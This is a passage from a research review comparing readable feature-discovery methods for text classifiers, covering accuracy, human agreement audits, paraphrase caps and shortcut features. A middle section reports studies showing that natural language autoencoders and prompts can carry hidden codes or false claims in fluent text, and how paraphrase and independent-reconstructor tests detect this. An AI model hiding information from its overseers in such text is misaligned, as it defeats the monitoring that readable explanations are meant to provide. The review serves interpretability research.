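| Sarcasm | 0.575 | 0.705 | 0.570 | 0.750 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.740 | 0.870 |

LFD averages 0.708, the text bottleneck model 0.707 and the sparse probe about 0.79. LFD and the text bottleneck model each win five tasks, so the stricter requirements did not lower average accuracy relative to the existing readable method. Both score about eight points below the sparse probe, which is not readable.

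The baseline achieved its best result, on sports news, largely through a concept that paraphrases the label. This concept, "mention of athlete or sports team", had a correlation of 0.94 with the label and reached 0.972 on its own, compared with 0.980 for the whole model. On the six tasks without an asterisk, LFD averages 0.631 and the baseline 0.605, but most of this difference comes from LFD's large win on advertisements.

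The LFD feature most correlated with the label, at 0.59, was a regular expression that detects a standard biography template in loan applications. The researchers had set τ to 1, which switches off the cap, to test whether the rest of the method would avoid paraphrases without it. It did on these ten tasks, but the cap remains untested, and 0.59 is just below the 0.60 that they use to define a near-paraphrase. The experiments also did not remove the matched pairs and the residual test separately, so they cannot show which of these kept the correlations low.

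All results come from one split of the data per task. Retraining the classifier on the same features changed accuracy by less than 0.005, but the researchers did not rerun the feature search, which probably causes much more variation. The errors in the five text bottleneck runs on restaurant reviews differed by more than half. The accuracies in the table are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests test sets of 200 texts. At that size, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.7 is about 0.03, more than LFD's lead on science and technology news.

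The comparison may also favour LFD because it used a reasoning model to propose LFD's features but ran Ludan and colleagues' text bottleneck model on gpt-4o-mini. Ludan and colleagues had used GPT-4, a larger model.

### The loss on sarcasm

LFD does 13 points worse than the baseline on sarcasm and no better than word counts. Wang and colleagues explain that sarcasm depends on context and tone, which a short list of narrow rules cannot capture. Much of the baseline's advantage comes from the concept "mock sincerity". That concept alone reached 0.713, slightly more than all six of the baseline's concepts together. Mock sincerity is close to a definition of sarcasm, so gpt-4o-mini was effectively judging whether each text was sarcastic.

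This is a fair but partial defence of LFD. Its 15 sarcasm features may be easy to apply, but at an accuracy of 0.575 they explain little about what makes a text sarcastic. The result on deceptive reviews is harder to defend, because word counts outperformed LFD by 14 points and are just as reproducible. LFD also costs $5–15 and takes 3–10 hours for each set of 1,000 texts, while the baseline costs $1–2. Its explanations are longer too, with a median of 21.5 features compared with 6.

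### Human audits of clarity and leakage

The researchers recruited 194 people online to apply the features for two tasks, one on sarcasm and the other on science and technology news. At least three people applied each feature's definition to the same 25 texts.

| Task | Annotators compared | LFD kappa | Text bottleneck kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | Human majority and language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
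| Science and technology | Two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology | Human majority and language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

People applied LFD's definitions much more consistently on both tasks, although the averages are still just below the method's own threshold of 0.70. The low agreement between people and the language model on the baseline's concepts matters for auditing because, if a person applies a concept's definition to a disputed text and gets a different value from the model's, the definition does not describe what the classifier used.

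Another 38 people rated how much each feature gave away the answer, from 1 for heavy leakage to 5 for none. LFD scored better on all ten tasks, with its largest leads on world news (2.17 points) and sarcasm (1.93). The scale gives its best score to any feature that is independent of the answer, including irrelevant ones. The ratings therefore need to be read alongside accuracy, especially on sarcasm.

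When two language models applied the definitions, their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.97 for LFD and about 0.20 for the baseline. None of the baseline's concepts reached 0.70. The LFD average includes the lexical features, which score 1 automatically. The baseline's result is surprising for "mention of athlete or sports team", since gpt-4o-mini's answers matched the label closely. Text bottleneck concepts usually have several possible answers, including "uncertain", which may have lowered agreement even where the basic idea was clear.

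### When models agree and people do not

Agreement between models is most informative for semantic features, which require judgement. On science and technology news, five semantic features had enough human ratings for a comparison. Their average kappa was 0.75 between the two models but only 0.39 between people, slightly below the 0.45 for the text bottleneck concepts on the same task. LFD's advantage in clarity on this task seems to come from its lexical features, though five features are too few to be sure.

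One explanation is that the two models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A second company's model is therefore a less independent examiner than it appears.

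*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found almost the same gap in a different coding task, with a kappa of 0.75 between two models and 0.45 between two people. But the kappa between one model and one of those people was 0.68, so human inconsistency may explain part of the gap.

Evidence from political science is more favourable to using models as annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 published studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and they tended to disagree on the same texts. Online workers agreed with the students less than the models did. Wang and colleagues also recruited online workers, so the human kappa of 0.39 may partly reflect careless reading.

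A threshold of 0.70 would nevertheless exclude much of what social scientists study. On a similar chance-corrected measure, the students' agreement reached 0.70 for only three of the 14 concepts (negative campaigning, taxes and fiscal policy). It was 0.46 for moral rhetoric and about zero for emotive rhetoric. The students had no training or practice round, and a clearer codebook raised agreement on one concept from 0.27 to 0.64. It may therefore be better to rewrite an unclear definition than to discard it as LFD does.

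Nakamura and colleagues also warn that high agreement does not show that a rule measures the intended concept. People can agree on a keyword count even if it measures the concept poorly. For example, a regular expression for final game scores might also match the result of a vote.

### Why correlation is a poor test for paraphrase

A legitimate cause can exceed a cap on correlation with the label, because correlation depends on the data, while whether a feature paraphrases the label depends on what its definition means. In the OR task, the label is 1 if c1 or c2 is 1. When the two concepts are independent and each is 1 half the time, the correlation between c1 and the label is 0.58. If c2 is instead 1 only a fifth of the time, the correlation rises to 0.82. A cap of 0.60 would then reject c1, even though its definition still covers only one of the two causes.

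The opposite error occurs when a model applies a paraphrase of the label inaccurately. On sarcasm, human raters gave the lowest possible score to four of the text bottleneck model's six concepts, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony". Yet none of the six correlated with the label above 0.60, so the cap would have accepted them all. Wang and colleagues also compare the wording of each definition with the label question. This addresses the problem more directly but, like a class-name filter, depends on how an embedding represents the two texts.

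Another approach is to consider how a feature relates to the outcome. *CoFEE* (Westermann, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find features that distinguish successful company founders from unsuccessful ones. The prompt requires every feature to be observable before the outcome and to have a plausible causal mechanism. It also forbids proxies based on prestige or on events after the outcome. These rules exclude features that merely restate success, but a strong cause of success can still qualify.

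With a simpler prompt, the second-best feature was "data completeness score". Successful founders may have fuller public profiles because they succeeded, and the feature was not in the top ten under the stricter prompt. The stricter prompt's top ten features also separated founders better. Success rates for founders with and without a feature differed by an average of 25.0 percentage points, compared with 21.7 under the simpler prompt. But the strongest feature under the stricter prompt was attendance at a top university, which looks like the kind of prestige proxy that the prompt forbids. A cap on correlation with the label would not have excluded it either, because its correlation with success is only about 0.22. It is also unclear how the timing rule would apply to sports news, where the label describes the text itself and not a later event.

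### Testing a dominant feature

A feature that dominates a model's predictions is suspect because it may paraphrase the label. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) reports such a feature in a model that predicts whether a Kickstarter project will reach its funding goal. GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 features per round after seeing pairs of projects that the model had ranked in the wrong order, and GPT-4.1-nano applied them to the project titles. The top feature is how specific the title's main noun is. Its average SHAP score, which measures how far a feature moves the predictions, is 2.25, while the next feature scores 0.24.

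The noun feature probably satisfies the second criterion, although Barlier and Skrlj do not report its correlation with the label. Its definition does not restate success, and the accuracy figures also suggest that it is not a paraphrase of the label. Adding ten generated features raised the AUC only from 0.744 to 0.764, whereas a yes-or-no feature that applied to 40% of projects, the same share that succeeded, and had a correlation of 0.60 with success would reach an AUC of 0.80 by itself.

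The SHAP score is harder to reconcile with such a small improvement. If it is in log-odds, the usual unit for this type of model, a shift of 2.25 multiplies or divides the odds of success by more than nine. A feature that raised the odds that much for half the projects and lowered them that much for the other half should allow an AUC of nearly 0.9. The feature may instead shift every project's odds by a similar amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

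The first criterion is a more serious problem for this feature. Only one model applied the definition, so kappa can't be calculated. The possible values include "moderately specific core noun" and "broad category noun". The description lists examples such as "guide", "album" and "art" without assigning them to values, so two readers could easily classify "guide" differently.

Another feature from the same study is less dominant but comes closer to paraphrasing its label. It rates the spelling and capitalisation of a Stack Overflow question's title, and it is the top feature in a model that predicts whether the question is of high quality. Ten generated features raised that model's AUC from 0.854 to 0.932. Still, correct spelling is a narrower claim than high quality, and a reader can check it without judging the whole question. This makes the feature more like the bone spur in the arthritis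 example than like "mention of sports terminology".

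## Whether readable text stops a feature from carrying hidden information

Several experiments have found text that people can read but that works for a model partly, or even entirely, for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The case for readable features depends on the assumption that ordinary language leaves no room for a private code, because training can't change what English words mean to people. If independent readers agree on what a definition means, that can confirm the definition is clear, but not that the model's score for it contains no other information.

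### Random words that identify birds

Yan and colleagues matched the accuracy of GPT-3's descriptions of birds with 512 random phrases, each made of one to five words drawn from the entire English vocabulary. Accuracy was not much lower with 256 phrases, but it dropped sharply with 64.

The researchers suggest a geometric explanation. The CLIP model they used represents an image as an embedding of 512 numbers, and each score measures how closely the directions of the image's embedding and a phrase's embedding match. Random phrases have nearly perpendicular embeddings, so the scores for 512 of them can together preserve almost all the information in the image embedding.

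Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that "red breast" pointed along (1, 0). The unrelated phrases "teapot" and "gravel Tuesday" might point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Since

0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 · (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0),

a classifier that adds 0.6 of the "teapot" score to 0.8 of the "gravel Tuesday" score gets exactly the score for "red breast". With as many phrases as dimensions, weighted sums can produce the score for any direction, provided that no phrase's embedding is itself a combination of the others. Any linear classifier on the image embedding can then be rewritten as a classifier on the scores, whatever the phrases mean. If the directions are truly random, 64 of them keep on average only an eighth of the embedding's squared length, and no choice of weights can recover the rest.

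Meaning matters more when the list is short. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These did better than random words in short lists, but their embeddings point in similar directions, so they did worse in long ones.

But a short list does not ensure that each score measures what its phrase describes. The researchers also compared annotators' graded judgements of bird attributes with CLIP's scores for them. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on each.

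| Number of attributes | Annotators' judgements | CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.75% | 12.64% |
| 16 | 7.15% | 26.41% |
| 32 | 9.78% | 28.69% |
| 312 | 43.37% | 52.60% |

With 32 attributes, CLIP's scores predict the species almost three times as well as people's judgements do. Yan and colleagues conclude that the human annotations are noisier, which probably explains some of the gap. But the gap is large, and a CLIP score for "black wing" may well also reflect the rest of the bird, much as a single knee concept in a jointly trained model carried information about the whole x-ray.

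*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth et al., 2023) found a similar effect in prompts that contain class names. Adding random words and characters to the names improved CLIP's accuracy about as much as adding GPT-3's descriptions had. Descriptions can still be useful without the name, since they did far better than chance on their own in later tests by Gare and colleagues.

### A prompt that reads as a different task

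A learned vector can also lie close to text unrelated to what the vector does. Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are trained vectors placed before a language model's input to make it perform a task. One way to interpret such a prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest word. They trained prompts to solve a task while staying close to a text of their choice, such as the description of a different task. The resulting prompts read as the chosen text but still solved the original task, with accuracy within about 2% of the best prompt of the same length.

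This is possible because the language model uses the exact vector, while the interpretation keeps only the nearest word. Many different vectors have the same nearest word, just as 0.1 and 0.4 both round to 0 in the OR example. The information that solves the task can be in the difference between the vector and the word.

The distance penalty of Yan and colleagues would have the same weakness if they kept the trained vectors instead of replacing them with phrases. Giving a vector a readable interpretation therefore protects against hidden information much less than having the model use only the text.

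### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for translating a language model's activations into English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes at a given layer as it processes each token. The method uses two models and passes information between them only as text.

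These experiments test the readability penalty but not label leakage itself, because the target is an activation rather than a class label. They are still relevant because training creates a similar incentive. It rewards a text for the information it gives another model, whether or not a person would get the same information from reading it.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The verbaliser is a copy of the language model that receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from, which reads z and estimates the original activation. Training minimises the squared error

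L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guesses the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass back through its choice of words. The verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation and becomes more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

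The loss doesn't require readable text. In early runs, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) continued to rise. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

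A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to its style after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a comparison between the verbaliser's current probabilities for the next token and those it had after the warm start. In outline, training maximises

E[r(h,z)] − β·E[KL(π(·|h) ‖ π₀(·|h))],

where r rises as the reconstruction error falls, π is the verbaliser's current distribution over texts, π₀ is its distribution after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

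The divergence penalty discourages hidden information but does not rule it out. Suppose the warm-started verbaliser is equally likely to write "big" or "large". If the trained verbaliser always writes "big" when some hidden property is present and "large" when it is absent, the choice carries one bit and adds one bit to the divergence. Training will favour this code if the bit improves the reconstruction by more than the added penalty. The penalty also does not measure whether the text is true, so a false sentence in the usual style may be penalised no more than a true one.

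### Looking for a code by rewriting the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. If information lies in the exact choice of words, a paraphrase should destroy it. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the bullet points each lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. They conclude that there is little evidence of steganography, meaning information hidden in ordinary-looking text, but expect that much stronger optimisation would eventually produce it.

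Two other rewrites harmed the reconstruction much more. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers reasonably point out that both remove information, so neither is clear evidence of a code. Still, contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing them harms the reconstruction, the reconstructor was using something other than their truth.

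Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A language model that had not been trained with the autoencoder rewrote each explanation without changing its claims. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the explanation of a different activation did, and shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and these can't be identified from their wording. The rewriter was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the test can't rule out conventions that it and the autoencoder shared before the autoencoder was trained.

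Paraphrasing also cannot remove a code carried by the content of false claims. If the verbaliser falsely mentions a particular king whenever some unrelated property is present, the French translation will mention the same king and so still encode the property.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small autoencoders trained on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes. Each text came from a template with slots for details, so the true content was always known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and called the claim grounded if the change noticeably worsened the reconstruction. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser made false claims that the reconstruction depended on.

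A separate reconstructor trained without any of that verbaliser's explanations could not use these codes. In the slots that carried them, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 with the original reconstructor to 0.08–0.23 with the independent one, while true claims stayed grounded. In the marketplace setting, one code used a detail that appeared in the text only after the point where the activation was taken. The activation could not contain that detail, so what the verbaliser wrote there conveyed something else.

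These experiments show that such codes can develop in readable text, but not that large autoencoders contain them. An independent reconstructor is a better test than a paraphrase because it did not learn the original pair's conventions. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin tried something similar with released autoencoders, giving explanations from one model's verbaliser to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the loss from switching was equivalent to 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss could come from private conventions and some from differences between the models' activations.

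### Starting from false statements

In a 2026 replication that Denamganaï also discusses, researchers tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only what Claude wrote in the initial descriptions.

In one version, every description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the explanations in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. A sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation, and it takes up part of a 150-token limit. Training would therefore have favoured removing it even if it had been true.

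In another version, Claude wrote false statements about the text. The table compares the result with ordinary training, based on whether a later Claude model judged that the claims fitted the text.

| | Ordinary descriptions | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

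The autoencoder that started from false statements eventually reconstructed almost as well as the one that didn't, but its explanations remained about a tenth as plausible. Ordinary training also made the explanations less plausible, so reconstruction could improve without the text becoming more accurate.

The false claims may not have contained a code. Claude almost always quoted the end of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything else false, and the final paragraph of an explanation usually describes the last token. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. An autoencoder trained with only the final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the false text may therefore have been filler around one accurate paragraph. But false statements that vary systematically with the topic could also help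 the reconstructor, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

The replication used only one 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, rather than the 100,000 in the original configuration. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found fewer unsupported claims in released autoencoders for larger models. The texts that the explanations were about contradicted or did not support 92.6% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 76%, still a high rate, for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

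### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. They imagine an explanation with two claims: that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the score would change little if the second claim were deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

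Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already found a related effect by deleting single claims from explanations. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that reconstruction favours truth to some extent. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser's explanation included the name of a real Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such a false claim can still help the reconstructor recover the right topic. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

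Denamganaï measured more directly the difference between an explanation identifying its activation and being true. The reconstructor scored each candidate explanation by how close its reconstruction came to the real activation. The original explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%. On average, changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

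The 60.2% is hard to interpret because the test assumes the original explanation is true. If over 90% of this autoencoder's claims lack support, as Lek and colleagues found, many comparisons were probably between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour either. The small change in reconstruction error is stronger evidence because it does not depend on that assumption. It shows that the reconstructor barely responds to a single detail.

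Dingeto reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims in explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the details seem to be missing from the activations. A simple classifier trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about one-third as well as it recovered the general topic, so the verbaliser often wrote details that had little basis in the activations.

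The explanations nonetheless contain much useful information in ordinary language. Lek and colleagues gave explanations from four released autoencoders to DeepSeek, another developer's language model that was not trained with any of them. DeepSeek chose the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time, and classified properties such as topic and tense with 79% to 86% accuracy. A private code could not explain these results, because DeepSeek had no chance to learn one.

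Some of this information may just repeat the input, since a summary of the preceding text also helps to reconstruct an activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers that had never encountered these fine-tuned models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied the word from the text, though they might have inferred it from the hints.

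Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an explanation to see whether its content affected the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit references in the explanation with references to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but not that the explanation describes the activation's role correctly. In a similar experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered the model's choices. The activation could represent a belief about rewards, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, or just the instructions in the prompt.

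### Attempts to improve the training

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the researchers measured it.

Lek and colleagues also identified a kind of information that the original loss does not reward. If activations have length 1, the best possible prediction after reading an explanation has an expected squared error of

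2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose the activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities and so carries one bit. But east and west average to zero, so the best error is still 2, exactly as it would be without an explanation.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor use the explanation to remove it. If the noisy activation looks equally close to north and east, the reconstructor can use the explanation "east or west" to choose east. The verbaliser's reward combines results from many noise levels, so partial information like this can now earn some reward.

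The table compares the two methods at the end of training. Writing defects are the average number per explanation.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, original | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, original | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

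The explanations remained about as useful for classifying the text and choosing its continuation. Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most claims in its explanations still lack support. The mathematics does not show why the explanations became more accurate, since the new reward does not require them to be true either. The researchers caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed.

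*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a language model to judge the claims in each explanation, and rewarded the verbaliser for true claims and penalised it for false ones during the last 50 steps of training on Qwen3-8B. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. A verbaliser can avoid false claims by saying very little, so the reconstruction loss is still necessary to make its text informative.

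Giving the verbaliser activations from several layers and from earlier positions improved most of its test scores. Scores on identifying a book's historical period and on naming a plausible method for a maths problem rose in the first 100 training steps, then declined while reconstruction continued to improve.

The explanations could still reveal information that the model did not report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period from explanations of its own activations than from the original text. The verbaliser began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so conventions shared by the two may have helped.

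Dingeto instead trained the language model whose activations the verbaliser describes. Small extra predictors, trained at the same time, kept chosen facts easy to recover from those activations. In the synthetic setting, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 0.06 to 0.44, but the reconstruction still depended on some false words. The extra predictors work much like the concept loss in a concept bottleneck model, because both compare what the model represents with facts researchers already know.

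### What each constraint can guarantee

Fluent text is readable, but it has plenty of room for hidden information. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes 7.6 bits, or about 0.05 bits per token in a 150-token explanation, so a few choices between equally natural words would be enough to encode the species. Such a code would increase a penalty like the one in natural language autoencoders by at most 7.6 bits, and training would favour it if knowing the species improved the rest of the objective by more than that. Fixed phrases remove the choice of words for each input, but the scores can still contain information that the phrases do not describe.

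Using few features limits how much of an image a classifier can recover by combining unrelated scores. The drop from 512 random phrases to 64 supports this. But the limit applies to the set as a whole, so the score for one short phrase can still carry the entire label.

When a reconstructor accurately recovers the target, the text must contain enough information for that reconstructor to do so, but it may carry the information through true statements, false ones or a code. Testing the text with an independent reconstructor can reveal private conventions, and comparing it with known facts can reveal false claims. Neither check would detect a paraphrase of the label, because the paraphrase can be fluent, short and true, and any reader can reconstruct the label from it.

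## Whether regularised features track the task or a shortcut

A feature can match its definition exactly, be easy for people to apply and differ in meaning from the label, yet predict the label only because of how the data was collected. Suppose a model predicts severe arthritis from 2,000 knee x-rays. Half come from a specialist clinic where 80% of patients have severe arthritis, and half from a general hospital where 20% do. Radiographers at the clinic put a small metal marker in the corner of every image, and the model learns the feature "a metal marker is visible in the corner".

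This feature would pass all the tests for leakage and paraphrase. Its values are correct, so they carry the same amount of information about the label as the true values do (0.278 bits). Two readers would almost always agree on whether the marker is there, and its definition does not restate "severe arthritis". Its correlation with the label is 0.60, which would be within a cap of 0.60.

Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Predicting severe arthritis whenever the marker appears is right for 80% of the training images and about 80% of new images from the same two hospitals, because the marker still identifies the clinic. If the general hospital adopted the marker and the clinic dropped it, this rule would be right only 20% of the time.

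Researchers can test for such a shortcut by changing its association with the label, as Koh and colleagues did when they moved birds to new backgrounds. They can also build data in which they know which features determine the label, or apply the finished model to data that someone else collected. Each test reveals a shortcut only if it changes that association, so a feature that relies on one specialist clinic's markers would still look reliable at a second clinic with the same markers.

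### A penalty on features that look irrelevant

Training can steer a classifier away from unwanted features if someone can identify them. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried this in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (2025), with text classifiers that use embeddings from Mistral-7B, an open language model. They mention hospital information and appointment dates as examples of what a diagnostic classifier should ignore.

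A single number in an embedding usually mixes several meanings, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 65,536 vectors, and the network could use at most 20 per embedding. They trained it first on about 711,000 user queries and then on the texts for each task. In the second stage, vectors that the task's texts had never activated learned to represent what the other vectors missed.

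Each vector is a candidate feature. For each one, GPT-4o-mini read the ten pieces of text that activated the vector most strongly, summarised what they had in common and rated how relevant this was to the task.

Let W₋ contain the vectors of the features judged irrelevant. The method first subtracts their contribution from the embedding x:

x₊ = x − σ(xW₋)W₋ᵀ,

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. It then trains a linear classifier with weights θ to minimise

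L_Y(f(x₊), y) + β·‖θW₋‖₁.

The second term sums the absolute dot products between the classifier's weights and the irrelevant vectors, so it is large when the classifier responds to them. Subtracting a feature is not enough because other features can act as proxies for it. Wu and colleagues give the example of deleting an applicant's gender but leaving the name "Alice".

A more direct penalty would measure how the classifier's predictions vary with each irrelevant feature across the data. The researchers calculated that this would take about 38,000 texts for a feature that appears in 1% of them. Their substitute compares the directions of feature vectors, so it penalises weight on "Alice" if the vectors for "Alice" and "female" point in similar directions. If the vectors are perpendicular, the classifier can use the name without penalty, however closely it follows gender in the data.

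The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, predicting which of two replies people prefer (reward modelling), and diagnosing respiratory illness from doctor-patient conversations.

| Method | Toxic chat | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 40.99 | 69.01 | 63.16 |
| Best other regulariser | 44.79 | 71.47 | 65.15 |
| Subtraction without the penalty | 40.78 | 67.54 | 64.14 |
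| Subtraction and penalty | 50.38 | 72.44 | 68.18 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The first two tasks also test transfer, because the researchers trained on one collection of conversations and tested on others. The gain of more than nine points on toxic chat suggests that the unregularised classifier had relied on something specific to its training data.

The diagnosis result is much weaker evidence. All 529 conversations came from one medical platform, so a shortcut specific to that platform would raise the test score too. The score also had a standard deviation of 6.11 points across six runs, twice the method's lead over the best alternative.

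Better transfer does not prove that the penalised features were shortcuts. The dictionary has far more vectors than the embedding has dimensions, so a large set of penalised vectors can cover almost every direction, and the penalty then shrinks all of the classifier's weights to some extent. Ordinary weight shrinkage reached only 42.68 on toxic chat, so the choice of directions probably matters, but penalising the same number of randomly chosen features would have been a better control.

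### Who decides what is irrelevant

People wrote the relevance guidelines, and GPT-4o-mini applied them. Many of its decisions are sensible. For toxic chat, for example, it accepted a feature that responds to requests to find someone's home and rejected one that responds to the word "According".

GPT-4o-mini's decision to judge one feature relevant to helpfulness is harder to defend. The feature responded to text about a Japanese mayonnaise, the Goldberg Variations and the video game Diablo II, and most of the ten excerpts end inside or just after an unusual name. GPT-4o-mini summarised them as references to diverse cultural items. The feature may simply detect names, in which case it avoided the penalty because the summary made it seem more relevant than it was.

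It is also unclear whether features rated "probably" were penalised as irrelevant. The possible ratings were "yes", "probably", "maybe" and "no". The main text of the paper counts everything below "yes" as irrelevant, but its appendix counts only "maybe" and "no".

A larger problem is that GPT-4o-mini can judge a feature's relevance from its meaning without knowing how the data were produced. It would probably reject the metal marker. But if only the clinic x-rays its patients standing, GPT-4o-mini might keep "The knee is bearing weight" because it sounds medically relevant, even though it identifies the clinic just as well as the marker does. It could also reject a feature that looks irrelevant but reflects something real.

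### Why "Chicago" predicts fake reviews

In a set of hotel reviews from Chicago, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake. A judge screening features for relevance might well discard it. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, instead looked for a broader pattern behind the word and tested whether that pattern held in other cities.

They trained a word-based classifier on 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews and selected 30 words that were strongly predictive in all ten rounds of cross-validation. They then used four language models to generate possible explanations for why these words might matter, which yielded nine "phenomena". One is that deceptive reviews tend to use generic terms and prominent place or brand names. This pattern could also apply to reviews from Houston, where the word "Chicago" would be useless.

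To score a review on a phenomenon, the researchers prompted Gemma-7B, another open language model, to write a hotel review with that property, then computed the probability that it would produce the review's exact words. They trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them deceptive. The last column follows from the precision and recall they report.

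| Features | Accuracy | F1 | Reviews flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 0.696 | 36% |
| Phenomena | 71.7% | 0.752 | 64% |
| Both | 77.9% | 0.751 | 39% |

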